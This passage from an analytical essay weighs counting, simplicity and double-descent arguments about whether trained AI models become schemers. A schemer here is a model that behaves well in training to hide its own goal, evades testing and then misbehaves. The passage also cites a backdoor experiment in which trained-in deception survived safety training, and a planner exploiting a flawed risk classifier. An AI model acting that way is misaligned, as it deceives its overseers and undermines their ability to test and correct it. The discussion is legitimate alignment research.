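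In a follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), he infers that if this bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, larger models with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones. In the earlier example with one noisy label, the shortest exact fit had a squared length of 2 with two weights and about 1.01 with three. Enlarging the set of available fits cannot raise the minimum length. The argument requires that training finds the simplest fit at both sizes and that simplicity is measured the same way for each.

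Hubinger was replying to the idea that inductive bias will stop mattering as datasets and models grow. In Bayesian statistics, enough data overwhelm almost any prior assumption. But a reader pointed out that inductive bias matters less when data are added and the model stays the same size, and more when the model grows and the dataset stays the same. Hubinger's conclusion therefore applies to models past the threshold. By the rough count in the previous section, a language model trained for a single pass over its pretraining corpus is far short of it.

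He worries that a strong simplicity bias might favor mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal objective. One general search procedure can replace a long list of separate rules, so its description may be short. The bias might also favor a simple stand-in for the intended goal. He adds more tentatively that the bias could encourage deceptive alignment, an older term for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. None of this follows from double descent alone, because the experiments measured test error and did not test for internal search or goals.

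One of several objections from readers of the follow-up was that double descent disappears with early stopping, so larger models keep doing better in realistic training. Nakkiran and colleagues' results support this, with one exception. Without a peak in test error, we can't separate the gains due to a better choice among exact fits from those due to greater flexibility. That removes Hubinger's clearest evidence, but an early-stopped network can still reach the same loss in many ways, so some bias must determine which one it learns.

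Hubinger also suspected that a Bayesian method would show double descent if it always picked the single most probable hypothesis from a growing class. Another reader asked what would happen if the method averaged over the hypotheses instead. The experiments by Cheng and Spiegel described earlier suggest that averaging would avoid a pronounced peak, since their approximate Bayesian average did not have one.

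A more damaging objection is that "simple" can mean either smooth or having a short description. A square wave has a short formula but jumps abruptly, while a gently curving line with thousands of random bends is smooth but takes a long description. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, and storing the weights with fewer digits does the reverse. Much of the theory of double descent concerns norms and smoothness, but the argument about internal search concerns description length. Even if SGD favors functions with short descriptions, and search procedures are among them, it may still favor others instead.

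One reader also doubted that a neural network can implement search compactly. An ordinary network uses each weight once per input, so each round of a repeated search needs its own weights, which training has to learn separately. This objection applies less to a language model that writes out its reasoning, because it reads its own output and reuses its weights for each new token.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

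In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use the success of large networks to attack the counting argument. They construct a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, there are more overfitting networks, so we should expect training to produce one. But training usually produces networks that generalize, so Belrose and Pope conclude that this way of arguing is unsound.

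Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. The training set has 992 problems. The number of functions that get all of them right is 19,999^99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would have roughly a one in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting more than half of the other problems right. Networks trained on this task nevertheless generalize to new problems.

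The same counting argument predicts that wider networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad. Belrose and Pope answer that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse. In a footnote, they limit this claim to networks that use the maximal update parametrization, which adjusts the spread of the initial weights and the learning rate to the network's width. The claim would be false without that limit, since Nakkiran and colleagues' networks got worse as they approached the interpolation threshold. Larger models can also rely more on misleading cues even as their average error falls.

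The example refutes the assumption that training picks uniformly among all functions that fit the training data. Some other way of counting might still predict both that networks generalize and that they scheme.

### The trouble with equal probabilities

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide the roll of a die into "six" and "not six", for example, the rule gives a six a probability of one half.

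Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in a footnote, makes the problem precise. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means.

| How we draw the chord | Probability that it is longer than a side |
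|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

In Bertrand's paradox, each method of choosing a random chord spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and we can't call any of them right until we know how the chord is produced. The claim that most possible goals lead to scheming has the same problem. The share of goals that lead to scheming depends on how we list them, and training might not choose evenly from that list.

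A count can still be informative if we also know how the selection works. Perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could build an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Mice have legs because natural selection favored animals that could move around, and counting sequences would not have revealed how strong that selection was. For AI systems, we would need to know how strongly a given training process selects for honest goals.

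Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails too, because the same reasoning would have given overfitting substantial probability. Carlsmith accepts the comparison but replies that this would have been a sensible view before anyone had seen the evidence. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems reasonable to give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Learning that he played golf last week, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, tells us little about where he ate. Likewise, the discovery that SGD avoids overfitting bears on scheming only if overfitting and scheming share something that SGD disfavors. This seems right to us as a defense of uncertainty, but it provides no positive evidence for scheming.

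### Whether a model has a goal that can be swapped

One way to rescue the counting argument is to adopt the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in explaining the outcome. If a model stored its goal in a separate "slot" and the rest of its machinery served whatever goal was there, the goal would explain the model's behavior, and we could count goals without counting functions.

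Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's restriction and this picture of AI systems. They think a model learns many habits, each triggered by particular situations, and that a goal is people's summary of the resulting behavior. They argue that machinery that could serve any goal would be hard to learn, because it would have to keep information that is useless for the training tasks.

They add that even an explicit internal objective need not govern what a system does. Hospital software, for example, might use a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably find one that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not start blackmailing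 the hospital's administrators, because the classifier did not learn to associate blackmail with low risk.

Carlsmith responds that goals do explain much of human behavior. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them. If AI systems also plan by reasoning about how to achieve explicit goals, it seems reasonable to treat those goals as causes of their behavior. The hospital example shows that a system can have an objective without pursuing it flexibly, but it doesn't show that all capable planners will be like that.

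### Counting programs or weights instead of functions

Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope's parallel argument should count algorithms or weight settings instead of functions, because many of them compute the same function. Suppose a model is a program of exactly 1,000 bits, and the bits it doesn't need can take any value. A general rule for addition might need 200 bits, which leaves 800 free, so 2^800 programs implement it. Storing the training answers might need 700 bits, which leaves 300 to determine the output on new problems in any way. Then only 2^300 programs memorize, and a random program that fits the data will almost certainly add correctly.

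In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes concludes that the counting and simplicity arguments are two versions of the same argument. A larger set of possible goals corresponds to a shorter description, because a program that leaves its goal unspecified can have arbitrary bits in that place. Neither version predicts overfitting, but he thinks both still favor schemers.

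Whether schemers outnumber honest models depends on what else a schemer needs. Suppose that any capable model needs 600 of its 1,000 bits for knowledge and planning. An honest model needs another 100 bits to specify the intended goal, which leaves 300 free. A schemer can have any goal, so it doesn't need those 100 bits, but it does need k bits for the extra reasoning that leads it to behave well in training. That leaves 400 − k bits free, so the ratio of schemers to honest models is 2^(100 − k).

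| Additional bits for scheming (k) | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 10^15 schemers for each honest model |
| 100 | Equal numbers |
| 150 | About 10^15 honest models for each schemer |

Byrnes in effect assumes that k is small. He argues that the dispute is about powerful systems, which can already plan and deceive, so scheming requires little more. Carlsmith suspects that the additional reasoning adds more to the description length than a simpler goal removes. We don't know either quantity for a real network, and a modest error in either reverses the answer. Description length also ignores running time. Byrnes grants that deception takes more computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but he thinks this may matter very little.

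Belrose objects that training adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than choosing among programs of different lengths. She thinks the possibilities should be weighed starting from the actual distribution of initial weights, which she would not call a counting argument. Hubinger says he would gladly count over weights but that nobody understands them well enough. Even such a count would not settle the matter, because gradient descent often finds better solutions than random sampling of the weights does.

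Byrnes also argues that experience with weaker systems may be a poor guide, because a model that is able to scheme could behave perfectly in training with almost any long-term goal. The same discussion includes a result by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training games fixed this. The new data removed the unintended rule without leaving a stranger one in its place. But a system that simply goes right earns less reward once the coin moves, whereas a schemer that knew it was in training would collect the coin wherever it was and lose no reward.

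### Whether simple solutions are the right ones

Both sides rely heavily on the assumption that training favors simple solutions. Explaining why networks generalize also requires assuming that simple solutions tend to be right.

Wilson argues for combining a flexible model with a preference for simpler solutions. In one test, he fit polynomials to data from three curves of different complexity. A 15th-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the curve and the amount of data.

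Wilson also argues that larger networks have a stronger preference for simplicity. Once trained, they can often be compressed into less total memory than smaller ones. He cites work by Maddox and colleagues, who found that larger trained networks had fewer effective parameters, and by Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions. This evidence supports Hubinger's inference that larger models are simpler, although none of it measures the simplicity of a model's goals. It also partly answers the objection about smoothness, because it concerns description length. Wilson regards the reason for the preference as an open question.

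Wilson connects simplicity to generalization through a more general form of the bound from the previous section. The penalty in this form depends on log(1/P), where P is the probability one assigns to the learned function before seeing the data. Any such assignment gives a valid bound, and one version guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

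Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds do not show that simple models are better in general. The penalty is small only for functions that the chosen assignment favors. We could choose a code in which some bizarre function has a one-bit name, and the bound would still hold, but that function would almost certainly fit real data badly. The functions that fit real data are also short in a natural code, but this is a fact about the data that the theorem doesn't explain.

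They contrast this with the classical guarantee, which depends on the simplicity of a whole class of models. The guarantee holds for a small class even if each model in it is complicated. A class with few parameters can still be very rich. The curves sin(ax) have a single parameter a, yet for any number of suitably placed points and any pattern of positive and negative signs, some value of a gives a curve with that pattern at those points.

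Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. The world itself may be simple, though they find this too sweeping to explain much. People may collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns, or the assumption may hold only in some fields. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables. An explanation based on the statistics of photographs would not let us predict which goals an AI system will learn.

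Hubinger's argument uses "simple" in two senses. In a footnote to *Inductive biases stick around*, he reasons that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalizes better, Occam's razor implies that the better one is simpler. This makes "simple" mean whatever generalizes well, but his conclusion that training favors internal search requires it to mean "short to describe". Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about simplicity arguments for scheming. They argue that if "simple" just means likely, we can't use it to find out which models are likely.

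### When two models behave alike in training

Suppose that an honest model and a schemer give the same output on every training example. Then for any given set of training data,

P(schemer | data) / P(honest | data) = P(schemer) / P(honest),

where the probabilities on the right are those we would assign before seeing the data. The data multiply both by the same factor, which cancels. More data of the same kind leave the ratio unchanged, so it depends entirely on which of the two the architecture and the training procedure favor.

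An overfitted network does badly on ordinary test examples, so low test error is evidence against overfitting. A schemer, however, would do well on the same examples. If it misbehaved on only one in a billion inputs of the kind used for testing, a test with a million of them would miss the misbehavior 99.9 percent of the time. Wilson's bound does not help either, because the schemer's average error would be almost exactly that of the honest model.

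Belrose and Pope maintain that a system that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters in practice. That is reasonable if those situations resemble the ones in training. As evidence that performance also carries over to quite different test sets, they cite work by John Miller and colleagues. But that work describes a trend across many models, which does not show how two equally accurate models differ. D'Amour and colleagues found that models from different training runs performed very differently on corrupted photographs, and that their accuracy on the original photographs did not predict these differences.

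Belrose and Pope also argue more directly that training disfavors scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in training. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to implement. These arguments are more relevant than the one about overfitting, because they concern a property on which honest models and schemers may differ. But they are brief, and the bias toward gradual change is only a tendency, since the networks that memorized random labels learned to treat similar images very differently.

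Hubinger points to an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. This is evidence that such behavior can persist once it exists, and that model size affects whether it does. It is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary training would produce the behavior, since the researchers trained it in on purpose.

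Other arguments for scheming depend on the order in which a model learns things. Carlsmith describes a model that acquires an unintended goal before it understands that it is in training. Once it understands, it behaves well to protect that goal, and training then puts little pressure on the goal to change. Counting the possible final models leaves out this history, though in the matrix experiments described earlier, the path of training explained results that no norm of the final solution could.

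Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their case against the counting argument removes one reason for a high estimate. But an estimate this low also requires evidence that training favors honest models over schemers that behave identically in training, and the evidence that networks generalize well does not show that.
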